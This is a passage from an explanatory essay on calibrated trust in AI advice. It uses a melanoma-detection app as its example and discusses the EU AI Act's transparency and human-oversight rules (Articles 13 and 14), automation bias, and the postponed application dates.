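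Tom's distrust might also be healthy in Paaßen and colleagues' sense. Perhaps he has read that the company earns a commission from the clinics it refers people to. Accuracy figures from the company would then do little to reassure him, and rightly so. Independent figures would help, and so would advice to show the spot to any doctor he likes, because he could follow that advice without trusting the company.

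### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on transparency and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limits and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. For a skin classifier, these could be people with different skin tones. This requirement comes close to aiming to calibrate the deployer's trust.

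Article 14 concerns the people a deployer assigns to oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says providers must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically. The article doesn't mention the opposite tendency, to reject good advice. Yet the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the uptake of trustworthy AI among the Act's aims. European lawmakers want people to use AI more and overseers to be wary of it. These aims are consistent only if the systems are good and the overseers are wary selectively.

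Making overseers aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. A tired overseer with 200 cases to review can know all about the bias and still approve every one. Someone with three minutes for each case needs more time, which teaching them about over-reliance will not provide. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

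These articles do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

A skin app that detects melanoma would normally be a medical device and so belong to the later group, but this could change. LexisNexis's *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a Commission proposal to move medical devices to a different section of the Act's list of products. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to products in that section, although lawmakers must take such requirements into account when writing the rules for each sector. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to that section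 but left medical devices where they were.

Even after August 2028, the woman at home would benefit only indirectly. She uses the app privately, so she is not a deployer, and no deployer has appointed her as an overseer. An app already on sale before that date would have to comply only if its design changed significantly afterwards.
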